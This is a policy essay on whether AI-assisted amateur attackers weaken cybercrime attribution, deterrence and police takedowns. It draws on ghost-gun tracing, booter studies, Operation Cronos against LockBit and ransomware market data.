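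Lone activists tend to make more mistakes than organisations with set procedures and experienced staff. Those mistakes should make attackers easier to identify if AI brings in more amateurs. Skill is only weakly linked to risk in Anthropic's data, so some of the dangerous users may also be careless.

But a small attacker has fewer opportunities to slip up. If each attack has a 5% chance of containing a revealing mistake, a group that attacks 20 times has a 64% chance of making at least one, and that mistake could help solve all 20 attacks. Someone who attacks twice has a chance of just under 10%. An amateur would have to slip up in 40% of attacks to be as likely to make a revealing mistake in two attacks as the group is in 20. Amateurs might well be that careless, but they can ask an AI model to check their plans for mistakes.

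Payments can link attackers even if their code and language are generic. The money trail connected Conti with Akira and four other brands. But this works only if somebody pays, and most ransomware victims now refuse. Attackers who want to spy or destroy may never collect any money.

Beginners also rely on other people's services, which keep records. A rented server can lead investigators to registration details and logs that a server in the attacker's home would not. An AI company may have even more records. Guru and colleagues could draw on users' activity across the chatbot, the programming agent and the developer interface. Such records can show an attacker's plans before the attack as well as the tools used in it.

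These logs could make it much more useful to know which model wrote a piece of malware, because investigators would know which company to ask. The company could then search its logs for distinctive parts of the code. This wouldn't work if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, and an account in a false name might not reveal who the attacker was.

### Guns without serial numbers

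American police have faced a similar loss of identifying marks. Licensed manufacturers have to put a serial number on every gun, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses it to trace guns from crimes to their buyers. But people can also assemble guns from kits or 3D-print them. Most of these guns have no traceable number, so they are called "ghost guns" (ATF, 2022).

From 2017 to 2021, ATF identified the buyer of 77% of all crime guns that police asked it to trace, according to its *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019* reports a figure of about 1% for privately made guns. Some privately made guns carry counterfeit marks, which can lead police to the wrong person.

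The number of ghost guns that police recovered and reported grew almost seventeenfold, from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. Part of the increase came from police learning to recognise them. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* shows that the share of all crime guns that ATF could trace rose over the same period, from 74.7% to 79.8%. Even after the increase, the number of ghost guns equalled only about 5% of the guns submitted for tracing. A rapid increase in untraceable attackers could similarly leave the overall rate of attribution almost unchanged for years.

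These percentages also overstate how much tracing helps solve crimes. In 2022 and 2023, police found only 13% of successfully traced guns with the person who had bought them. A trace gives detectives somewhere to start, much as a match with known malware does.

Investigators can also start somewhere else. In Wisconsin, ATF and a local drug task force investigated a convicted felon who was trading homemade guns for methamphetamine, and found 3D printers in his basement. In Ohio, police found two gun makers while investigating extremists in the National Guard. In both cases the makers were selling to other people. Someone who made a single gun and told nobody would have been much harder to find. Criminal records don't always help either, since 29% of the ghost gun traffickers whose backgrounds ATF reported had no known criminal activity.

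A 2022 regulation made many gun kits subject to the same rules as finished guns, including serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). California's recoveries of ghost guns fell from 10,877 in 2021 to 8,340 in 2023, according to Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* But they were already slightly lower in 2022, and the rule took effect only that August, so it may not be the main cause. The rule also depends on having a seller to regulate. A person with a 3D printer can make a gun without a serial number, just as a person with an open-weight model can avoid an AI company's logs.

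### When one person can do a lot of damage

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. Many hackers escape because they do too little damage to justify a long investigation. When the target is valuable, its owner and the government have reason to spend much more on finding the attacker. Valuable targets are also usually harder to attack, so attackers must prepare more and run more risk of exposure.

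Rid and Buchanan also found that investigators' effort depends largely on how much damage an attack does. A difficult target can narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had to test it on the same type of centrifuge that Iran used, which no criminal gang and few governments could have done.

Lindsay's point about victims should hold whoever the attacker is. If a teenager shut down a country's hospitals, investigators would look as hard as they would for a foreign army. Even among 1,000 suspects, they might need only one more good clue.

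His point about attackers is weaker, because it assumes a very damaging attack takes a large operation. The person who breached nine Mexican government agencies with AI's help worked alone, with no colleagues who might inform on them. When AI can supply the skill, investigators can no longer rule out amateurs because an attack is sophisticated, so they have more suspects to consider. Intelligence agencies may have watched a foreign army's hackers for years, but they would have to start from nothing with a lone newcomer. They might still find that person, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent a second attack.

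Lindsay's argument also gives little reason to expect attackers to be identified when harm is spread over many small attacks. A single theft of €50 million would attract a serious investigation. A thousand thefts of €50,000 by different people would do the same damage, but most of the thieves could reasonably expect that nobody would investigate them.

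## Does the threat of punishment still deter many small attackers?

A thief who expects no investigation has little to fear from the law, however long the sentence. In the simplest account of deterrence, a potential attacker compares the gain from an attack, g, with the penalty, S, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, p. The threat works when

p × S > g

If an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 100 if punished, the police and courts need to punish more than one attacker in ten to deter attacks. Suppose they can punish 50 a year. With 100 attackers, each faces a 50% chance of punishment, for an expected loss of 50. With 500, the chance falls to 10% and the expected loss equals the gain. With more than 500, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

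### Safety in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people are able to attack. If they all do, each faces a 5% chance of punishment and an expected cost of 5, which is too low to make anyone stop. If none of them do, the first to try would certainly be punished, so nobody starts. Both situations are stable, even though the people, police and laws are the same. The tipping point is 500 attackers. With slightly fewer, the expected cost exceeds the gain and some attackers give up, which raises the risk for the rest. With slightly more, attacking is worth the risk, so others join and the risk to each attacker falls further.

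In *When Brute Force Fails*, the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) illustrated what he called "enforcement swamping" with 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day, so if everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3. Four attendants would raise it to $12, making it cheaper to park legally. Once the drivers complied, three attendants could move on, because one could ticket the few remaining offenders. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect.

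The same reasoning suggests how AI could cause lasting damage. If only 400 people were able to attack, each would face an expected punishment of 12.5 even if all of them attacked, so widespread crime couldn't last. If AI increased the pool to 1,000, widespread crime could last. A rush of newcomers might start it, and it would then continue even if the pool shrank to 600.

Real offenders differ in what they stand to gain and rarely know how likely they are to be punished, so the change would probably be more gradual. Kleiman argues that quick, predictable penalties usually deter them better than severe ones that come rarely and late.

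### Splitting the same amount of crime

In these examples, more offenders also means more crime. If total crime stays the same, each small attacker gains less, so a smaller threat should be enough to deter them. Whether fragmentation still weakens deterrence depends on how penalties vary with the size of the crime. The table compares two ways of dividing a total gain of 10,000 when the police can punish 50 offenders.

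| | 50 attackers gain 200 each | 1,000 attackers gain 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment | 100% | 5% |
| Expected cost if every penalty is 300 | 300 (enough to deter) | 15 (enough to deter) |
| Expected cost if the penalty is ten times the gain | 2,000 (enough to deter) | 5 (too little to deter) |

Fragmentation doesn't change deterrence if the penalty is fixed, because the risk and the gain shrink together. But if the penalty is proportionate to the crime, small attackers escape deterrence. Courts usually punish small crimes less, though not in strict proportion, so the real effect is probably somewhere in between. Small cases may also take less work, which would let the police handle more than 50 cases, but tracing a small theft across several countries can be nearly as hard as tracing a large one.

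### Who gets punished first

Police with a fixed budget can sometimes deter more people than they can punish by announcing whom they will punish first. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so neither obeys. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he obeys to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too, and the authorities don't have to punish anyone. In theory, this works for any number of people.

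A list of known offenders would miss newcomers, but police could rank attacks instead of people. They might announce that they will first pursue anyone who attacks a hospital. If attackers gain 10 and the penalty is 100, catching more than one in ten would be enough to deter them. Police would still have to identify some attackers, and Kleiman warns that authorities who don't carry out a threat make their next one less believable.

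### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Even a government with ample resources may hesitate to retaliate if it might hit the wrong country. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several potential attackers. When an attacker has an opportunity, it attacks if the benefit outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender sees a clue that may point to the wrong attacker, and it may also miss an attack or detect one that never happened. It estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty from the clue and from how often each one attacks. The defender gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough.

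Suppose there are two attackers, A and B. Each attack leaves a clue that points to the real culprit 60% of the time and to the other attacker 20% of the time. The defender retaliates if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. When A and B are equally active, a clue pointing to B is right 75% of the time, so B faces retaliation. If A becomes three times as active, the same clue is right only 50% of the time, and the defender holds back. B can now attack up to 50% more often before the clue again makes the defender 60% sure.

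This limit on B explains why the model has only one stable outcome, unlike the parking example. In the parking example, police capacity runs out as the total number of offences grows. In this model, suspicion depends on each attacker's share of the attacks, so if A and B both attacked twice as often, each would be as suspect as before. AI that turns a harmless bystander into a capable attacker would therefore make the others bolder, but the model gives no reason to expect a runaway rise in attacks.

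The result depends on the defender's uncertainty about who attacked, because with perfect attribution A's behaviour would make no difference to B. It also depends on the defender deciding how to respond after each attack. If the defender could commit in advance, for example through a military doctrine, every attacker would attack less, and a more aggressive A would no longer always embolden B. Attackers must also have some idea of how suspicious their rivals look, which is more plausible for intelligence agencies than for teenagers. In the model, retaliation is always worthwhile once the defender knows who attacked. That assumption suits conflicts between governments better than a €50,000 theft, which the police might ignore even if they knew who did it.

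Amateurs can still affect how governments deter each other. In 1998, American investigators at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. After such a mistake, the United States might hesitate to retaliate if Iraq really did attack. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government could be better off not detecting the teenagers at all than mistaking them for Iraq.

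States also shift blame on purpose. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that Russia would have held back without another country to imitate.

Baliga and colleagues advise governments to direct extra threats at the attackers most likely to be deterred by them, who may not be the most aggressive. These include attackers who are easy to identify or have a lot to lose from retaliation. A newcomer with no history is hard to identify, which makes it a poorer target for these threats.

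### LockBit's move away from America

Established ransomware groups are easier to threaten than small attackers, and LockBit may have changed its targets to avoid punishment. American organisations used to make up more than half of its victims, according to Check Point Research. In the first quarter of 2026, two years after police disrupted the group, they made up 21.2%. Italy and Brazil accounted for 8.6% each and Turkey for 5.1%. Check Point suggests that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue ransomware groups aggressively.

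If so, the threat of punishment protected Americans by diverting attacks to other people. LockBit listed 163 victims that quarter, twice as many as in the quarter before.

Check Point also offers a more ordinary explanation. LockBit relaunched in September 2025 and recruited affiliates for a deposit of about $500, and the new affiliates may come from other parts of the world. Nobody has found a forum post announcing a change of targets. Some of the listings may also be recycled or invented.

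Some ransomware groups mostly attack American organisations, which made up 85.1% of Play's victims, 76.2% of Sinobi's, and 27 of the 29 claimed by a newer group, Genesis. But they made up only 11.4% of Tengu's, and Check Point believes that this group avoids the United States deliberately. The Gentlemen also had few American victims, probably because of where its hacked firewalls were, though Check Point doesn't rule out fear of American police. Clearly, not all ransomware groups share this fear, but a group that has already lost its servers to the police might be more cautious than one that hasn't. Investigators could test this by checking whether affiliates who worked for LockBit both before and after the police operation changed their own targets.

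### Warning beginners

Much of the best evidence on deterring small attackers comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young video game players. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened when police acted against the sellers and their customers.

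They used decoy servers to count attacks each week, and modelled the counts from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for the upward trend and for seasonal changes, such as extra attacks during school holidays. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number, and found five that matched known events.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
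| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the dips in attacks first and matched them to events afterwards, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Their timeline has about a dozen court cases, arrests and closures, and most had no matching dip. They conclude that sentences have no consistent effect. The vDOS sentence, for example, had no statistically significant effect in the United States, Germany or Poland. Other events may have contributed to the large fall around the Mirai case. Closures can also reduce attacks without deterring anyone, because customers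 can't find a working site.

The clearest sign of deterrence came from advertisements. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in the UK who searched for booters a warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in Britain and the United States, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3. During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American one rose to 6.8. Attacks also kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland, at least until police closed the booter Webstresser in April 2018. British attacks began growing again a few months after the adverts stopped. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new people from starting, rather than persuading existing users to stop.

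This is still only one campaign in one country, and it began within days of a British court handing down the vDOS sentence. Few people seem to have responded to the adverts, which drew 517 clicks in the first month. If the adverts halted the growth of attacks across the country, then either seeing the warning was enough to deter many people, or the few hundred who clicked would otherwise have launched a great many attacks.

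Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, ran a stronger test. They studied seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They checked whether attacks fell relative to six countries without campaigns, including Belgium and Germany, where attacks had previously followed similar trends. The results were mixed, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

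The adverts could still have had a modest effect that was hard to detect. Both studies grouped attacks by the victim's country, but the adverts reached people in the attacker's country. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If adverts stopped a fifth of the attacks from the Netherlands, attacks on Dutch targets would fall by about 10%, and normal weekly variation could easily hide a drop of that size. Google also cut the Norwegian campaign short for allegedly breaking its rules.

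Collier and colleagues doubt that the British adverts worked by making people weigh up the risk of punishment. Booter users commonly believed that the attacks did little harm and were effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted this. But learning that something is illegal can make a person both more ashamed and more afraid, and the attack counts can't show which of these mattered. Police have also set up fake booter sites. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, argues that these make customers worry that any seller might be the police. One fake site could unsettle thousands of buyers, so this threat doesn't weaken as the number of attackers grows. But it works only on people who have to buy from someone. A beginner using an AI model on their own computer would see neither the fake site nor the search adverts.

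### Who has less to fear in a crowd

Criminals who want money come closest to weighing risk against gain, so they should be the most likely to stop fearing punishment as their numbers grow. This applies mainly to small operators in countries where police could arrest them. The leaders of a big ransomware brand would remain a police priority however many others joined in. Criminals whose governments won't extradite them already had little to fear. Attacks on Russian targets, for example, showed no statistically significant drop after the Webstresser arrests.

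Thrill-seekers often don't think about their odds of being caught. The Osaka student who publicly announced his attack on a chain of internet cafes may be an example. If a warning can change such people's minds, reaching 10,000 of them costs little more than reaching 1,000. But if more of their friends attack and get away with it, that would strengthen their belief that nobody minds.

Ideologues may value an attack more than they fear any realistic penalty. If success is worth 150 to someone, even a guaranteed penalty of 100 won't stop them, so it makes no difference to them if busier police catch fewer attackers. Punishment can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge. To deter attackers who don't fear punishment, defenders have to convince them that their attacks will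 fail.

States that carry out cyberattacks don't benefit from overstretched police, because they fear retaliation by other governments rather than arrest. A crowd of small attackers gives them cover only if its attacks could be mistaken for a state's. Petty fraud and denial-of-service attacks for hire rarely resemble espionage, so most newcomers provide little cover. An amateur who can use AI to break into a government network provides much more.

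## Do takedowns still work when no group dominates?

Police can interrupt attacks without catching the attackers, by seizing the servers and software used in the attacks. This is often the best option against criminals in Russia, which doesn't extradite its own citizens. The best-documented case is Operation Cronos, in which police from ten countries acted against LockBit in February 2024. Check Point Research estimates that LockBit was then responsible for 20–30% of the victims on leak sites. Qilin, the largest group in the third quarter of 2026, was responsible for only 13%, so an equally successful operation today would remove a much smaller part of the market.

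### Inside Operation Cronos

Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Cronos against the ransomware group LockBit. The agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that investigators infiltrated LockBit's network, collected its records and took control of its services, including the leak site and the system that affiliates used to run their attacks. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) adds that police got the source code. Police arrested two members, in Poland and Ukraine, and seized hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets, according to Security Affairs' *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation*.

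To embarrass LockBit, police then published information about the group and its affiliates on the leak site it had used to name its victims. The group's leader, known as LockBitSupp, had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him.

Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how police brought the site back again in the autumn with a countdown to further announcements. One was the arrest of a suspected LockBit developer who had gone on holiday. Another identified the affiliate "Beverley" as Ryzhenkov, an alleged member of the Russian crime group Evil Corp. Authorities quoted by SecurityWeek say he sought at least $100 million from LockBit victims.

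The publicity was meant to destroy trust. Ransomware groups make a living by deceiving and stealing, but they need victims and affiliates to trust them. Smeets examines this "trust paradox" in *Ransom War*, a book on how these groups operate.

LockBit's own records showed that it deserved little of this trust. It didn't routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, and some of the decryption tools it supplied didn't work. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the attacker. But the affiliate stayed, prepared another 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

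By May 2024, the National Crime Agency counted 69 active LockBit affiliates, down from 194. It also found that the group's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and that the remaining affiliates seemed less skilled. The affiliate counts probably overstate the change, because the 194 were all the affiliates police had identified up to February, including 46 who never prepared an attack. The fall in attacks is better evidence, but it covers less than three months and comes from the agency that ran the takedown.

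Ransomware as a whole did not decline. In Check Point Research's figures, leak sites listed about 326 victims a month in the first quarter of 2024 and about 420 a month over the next two quarters. The rise might have been steeper without Cronos, but other groups more than made up for LockBit's losses.

### A comeback with fewer customers

LockBit tried to return in December 2024 with a new version, LockBit 4.0. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that Smeets compared the group's leaked data with records that police had seized. He found that 80 affiliates had received ransoms before Cronos, but that LockBit 4.0 brought in only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025.

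These figures count different things, since an affiliate can collect many ransoms. Even if each of the 80 affiliates had collected only one ransom over the 21 months that the police records cover, that would be nearly four payments a month, compared with fewer than two for LockBit 4.0. Smeets concluded that LockBit was "a shadow of its former self" and that its reputation was beyond repair.

LockBit was embarrassed again in spring 2025, when a hacker broke into its control panel. Arete notes that the leaked database listed 75 users and stored their passwords as plain text. The Russian-language forum XSS had banned LockBitSupp after a quarrel with another user, and its members voted against letting him back. He launched LockBit 5.0 in September 2025 on another forum, RAMP, which the FBI seized four months later.

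This version did much better, with 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, almost 8% of the total, which put LockBit in fourth place. According to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), LockBit listed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June 2026, but only four to ten a week from early August. All ransomware groups together averaged about 218 a week that quarter, so LockBit's share had fallen to between 2% and 5%.

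Smeets may still be right about LockBit's reputation. Leak sites mostly show victims who didn't pay, so a group can look busier than before when victims no longer trust it. Data on payments to LockBit 5.0 would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published any.

The National Crime Agency says that affiliates used to pay thousands to join LockBit, while version 5.0 asked for a deposit of about $500. The lower price may be another sign that LockBit had lost affiliates' trust, though it may just have wanted to recruit faster.

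### What removing one group achieves

If a group carries out a share s of all attacks, and a fraction r of those attacks resume elsewhere after police close it, total attacks fall by

s × (1 − r)

The table assumes that half of the attacks resume.

| Group that police close | Share of attacks | Fall in total attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant group | 40% | 20% |
| LockBit before Cronos | 20–30% | 10–15% |
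| Qilin, third quarter of 2026 | 13% | 6.5% |
| A small group | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average group outside the top ten, third quarter of 2026 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Police would have to close 40 groups with a 1% share each to match the effect of closing one with a 40% share, and each small group would take more than one-fortieth of the work. Operation Cronos took months of planning, according to a Europol official quoted in Fortune (2024), and closing a small group can also mean finding servers in several countries and getting a court order for each.

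Police may have to follow whatever lead an attack gives them rather than choose the biggest group. If they pick an attack at random and close the group behind it, that group's expected share of attacks is the Herfindahl index, H. For example, a group with 10% of attacks has a 10% chance of being picked, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.1 to the average. If a fraction r of the closed group's attacks resume, the expected fall in total attacks is H × (1 − r), or (1 − r) divided by the effective number of groups. The effective number of groups rose from about 16 in the first quarter of 2026 to 25 in the third. If half of the closed group's attacks resume, the expected fall from one takedown therefore shrank from roughly 3% to 2%.

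A takedown's effect depends as much on the fraction of the group's attacks that resume elsewhere as on the group's size. Affiliates keep their skills when a platform closes, and KrebsOnSecurity (2024) points out that some LockBit affiliates were already working with several groups. If 90% of Qilin's attacks resumed elsewhere, closing it would reduce total attacks by only 1.3%. Arresting everyone in a closed group with 4% of attacks could reduce the total by 3.2%, if only a fifth of its attacks resumed. But closed groups don't recruit openly, and Global Initiative (2024) describes them as much harder for police to penetrate.

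Pressure on one person can sometimes stop a smaller group. The operator of Devman, a former affiliate of Conti and Black Basta, was on Interpol's wanted list by January 2026, and all three of Devman's leak sites were offline by early February. The group listed 82 victims in the previous quarter but only 25 in this one. Those 82 victims gave Devman just 3.4% of the market, however, and its attackers may have moved to other groups.

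Research on networks helps explain why targeting matters less in a fragmented market. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared networks with a few highly connected hubs to networks in which all points have similar numbers of links. They removed points and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of points at random hardly changed that average, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network without hubs, it made little difference which points they removed.

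Knowing whom to remove is therefore valuable when a network has hubs, and much less so when its members are all similarly connected. The comparison has limits, because distance in a network is not the same as harm, and an attacker who works alone may not need connections. A market with many small attackers may also still have hubs among its suppliers.

The model also assumes that a network can't repair itself, whereas criminals look for replacements. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) allowed for this in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, using Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing cannabis. Their simulations removed people with many contacts or specialist roles, among others, and the remaining members formed new links to fill the gaps.

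None of the strategies was very effective, and the networks sometimes became more efficient than before. But the new links people formed to recover also left them more exposed. Duijn and colleagues recommend acting early, before a network has organised itself to survive such losses, and keeping up the pressure for a long time. If an AI model could replace the missing specialist, a group might recover without approaching anyone new, and police would lose that chance to detect it.

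### Where attackers and customers go

RansomHub shut down in the spring of 2025 for reasons that remain unclear, and its affiliates soon moved to other groups. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, Qilin went from 36 victims a month to 75, INC Ransom from 23 to 39, and Play from 28 to 33. DragonForce's monthly victim count roughly tripled after RansomHub closed.

Qilin, INC Ransom and Play together gained 60 victims a month, about 11% of the market. RansomHub accounted for about 10% of known attacks over the year to June 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups*. The three groups' growth was therefore large enough to replace RansomHub, though some of it must have had other causes, since Play, for instance, doesn't take on affiliates.

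The data on booters is much better. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of closures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, including nine whose addresses they had already seized in December. Some of the researchers worked with the police, and the seized addresses led to a page the researchers ran, which let them count visitors.

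Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically within two days. Operators had also got quicker at replacing their sites. Among booters that police seized twice, the median time between registering a new address and reopening was one hour.

But most customers didn't follow. The 48 booters received 20,000–25,000 visits a day before the first wave, and their replacements settled at about 5,000. Attacks also fell in all four sets of weekly counts that Vu and colleagues used.

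| Source | Before first wave | After first wave |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT's customers (attack type typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million |

Attacks fell for six weeks at most after the first wave of takedowns, and the second wave had no clear effect. The first drop may be partly seasonal, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the counts also fell significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

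Vu and colleagues found that the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns. This fits the argument about concentration, since police could close half of the sites and still leave most of the capacity in place. After a smaller takedown in 2018, a large booter absorbed much of the lost business. This time the large booters stayed about the same size, and the recovery came from small new sites. A quarter of visitors to the seized addresses tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of other booters.

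Illegal drug markets recovered in a similar way. In July 2017 the FBI and its partners closed AlphaBay, then the largest market on the dark web. Many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police had taken it over. The police ran Hansa for about a month, collecting information on buyers and sellers, before closing it too.

ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, traced bitcoin payments around 24 unexpected dark web market closures, some by police and some by owners who ran off with the money. Users who moved generally went to a single surviving market, usually the biggest, and their trade soon recovered. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at sellers who moved to Dream Market after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. They saw signs that Hansa's closure did more damage than AlphaBay's,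 with sellers more inclined to start again under new identities and so give up the ratings that attract buyers.

The Dutch operation worked because police could guess where AlphaBay's customers would go. If customers could choose among fifty similar sites, police would have to be running the right one, or many of them. Fragmentation therefore also makes it harder to use one site's closure to catch the customers who move to another.

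### Breaking up large groups

Takedowns may be one reason no group dominates. S-RM (2025) reports that the number of ransomware actors almost doubled compared with 2023, and considers police action the probable direct cause. Ransomware analyst Allan Liska told The Record that running a large platform had become "incredibly dangerous" because any new affiliate might be working for the police. Affiliates can instead join a more selective group or start their own.

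If that is right, takedowns make growth riskier, which leaves more groups that are too small to justify a police operation. The security company Malwarebytes found that about 50 new groups appeared each year and 30 left, according to The Record. Police would need to close an extra 20 groups a year to keep the number steady, assuming that none of the closures produced new ones.

The effect may be temporary. Check Point Research has repeatedly seen the surviving groups absorb scattered affiliates and grow, which eventually gives police another large target. If AI makes it easier for affiliates to stay independent, such targets could become rarer.

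Mexico's campaign against its drug cartels is the best-known example of how breaking up criminal groups can backfire. From late 2006, the government focused on capturing or killing cartel leaders. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, compared places where a leader was captured or killed with similar places where none was. Cartel killings rose, mostly in the first six months. Homicides among the general population also rose, and stayed high for longer. Removing lieutenants increased violence only in places that were important for transporting drugs.

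Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Kingpin approaches to fighting crime and community violence*. Homicides rose sharply in the municipality where the authorities caught a leader, and by less in other areas where the leader's organisation operated. One likely reason is that removing a leader sets off fights over succession and leads rivals to try to seize the weakened cartel's territory.

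Ransomware groups have little reason to fight in this way because they don't control roads or ports, and two of them can attack companies in the same city without meeting. The police actions also had different targets. Police in Mexico removed the leader but left the organisation's guns, routes and local members, whereas Operation Cronos seized the servers and ruined the group's reputation, but the leader stayed free and eventually rebuilt.

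Splits can still make things worse for ransomware victims. The attacker who stole data from Change Healthcare, an American medical payments processor, was working with the group ALPHV. When ALPHV collapsed, he offered the same data through RansomHub, so the company faced a second round of extortion. Small groups may also be less competent. Obscura's ransomware has a bug that permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, whether or not the victim pays. Such damage may be the closest equivalent to the violence that spread beyond the cartels, but nobody appears to have measured whether it increases after a takedown.

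### Costs, trust and intelligence

Defenders of takedowns argue that much of the benefit doesn't show up in attack counts. Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025) notes that LockBit was still struggling nearly a year after Cronos, and calls the operation one of the few in which police destroyed a criminal brand as well as its technology. S-RM adds that ransom payments slowed even as the number of groups grew, though it acknowledges that better backups and victims' declining fear of leaks may have contributed.

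A takedown can make crime less profitable without making it less common. If attackers earn less per attack, have to rebuild their systems and lose customers, some may eventually quit. Of the 23 booters that never returned after the first wave, two openly gave up, and at least one operator tried to sell the site's source code. One message described the business as risky and unsustainable. Yet Vu and colleagues suspect that closures may drive out only the less committed operators. They argue that takedowns would still succeed if they turned denial-of-service attacks from a mass market into something only skilled individuals can do. That would matter less if AI let unskilled people carry out the attacks too.

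Distrust can spread well beyond the group that police attack. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, compares ransomware gangs after the infiltration of LockBit and Hive to people pointing guns at each other. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on the forum where booter users talk than researchers had seen five years earlier, and less belief that the attacks are legal. These effects don't require a dominant group. But a small crew without a brand has no reputation for police to destroy, and someone who works alone with an AI model has no partners to distrust.

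These broader benefits are harder to check than attack counts, so it would be easy to call any operation a success. Police could make a claim of success more convincing by saying beforehand what they expect to change, such as the ransoms a group collects, the price it charges affiliates or how many affiliates are still active a year later. They could then compare the results with those for similar groups they left alone.

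The intelligence from Cronos is easier to verify. Police obtained more than 2,500 decryption keys from LockBit's systems, along with the means to identify 194 affiliates, and the National Crime Agency used the information to contact nearly 240 British victims. Investigators could get all this from LockBit because the group had stored it in one place. If the same 194 people had worked independently, police would have had to find and break into as many as 194 separate systems.

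## Can AI companies prevent misuse by tracking known attackers?

An AI company has records of what people do with its models, whereas police had to break into LockBit's systems to learn who its affiliates were. If 194 criminals who have never met all use the same chatbot, the company that runs it may have evidence about each of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft employ investigators to find such people, cut off their access and sometimes take them to court. This approach resembles intelligence-led policing, which assumes that a small number of offenders cause most of the harm.

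### Criminals before crimes

The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe's *Intelligence-led policing* (2003) describes how British police turned to this approach in the early 1990s, when crime was rising and the government wanted better value for money. Until then, officers had mostly responded to reported crimes. An influential 1993 report by the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, argued that police would achieve more by concentrating on criminals than on individual crimes. In intelligence-led policing, analysts use informants, surveillance and past cases to work out who is responsible for a lot of crime, and senior officers use the findings to decide whom to pursue.

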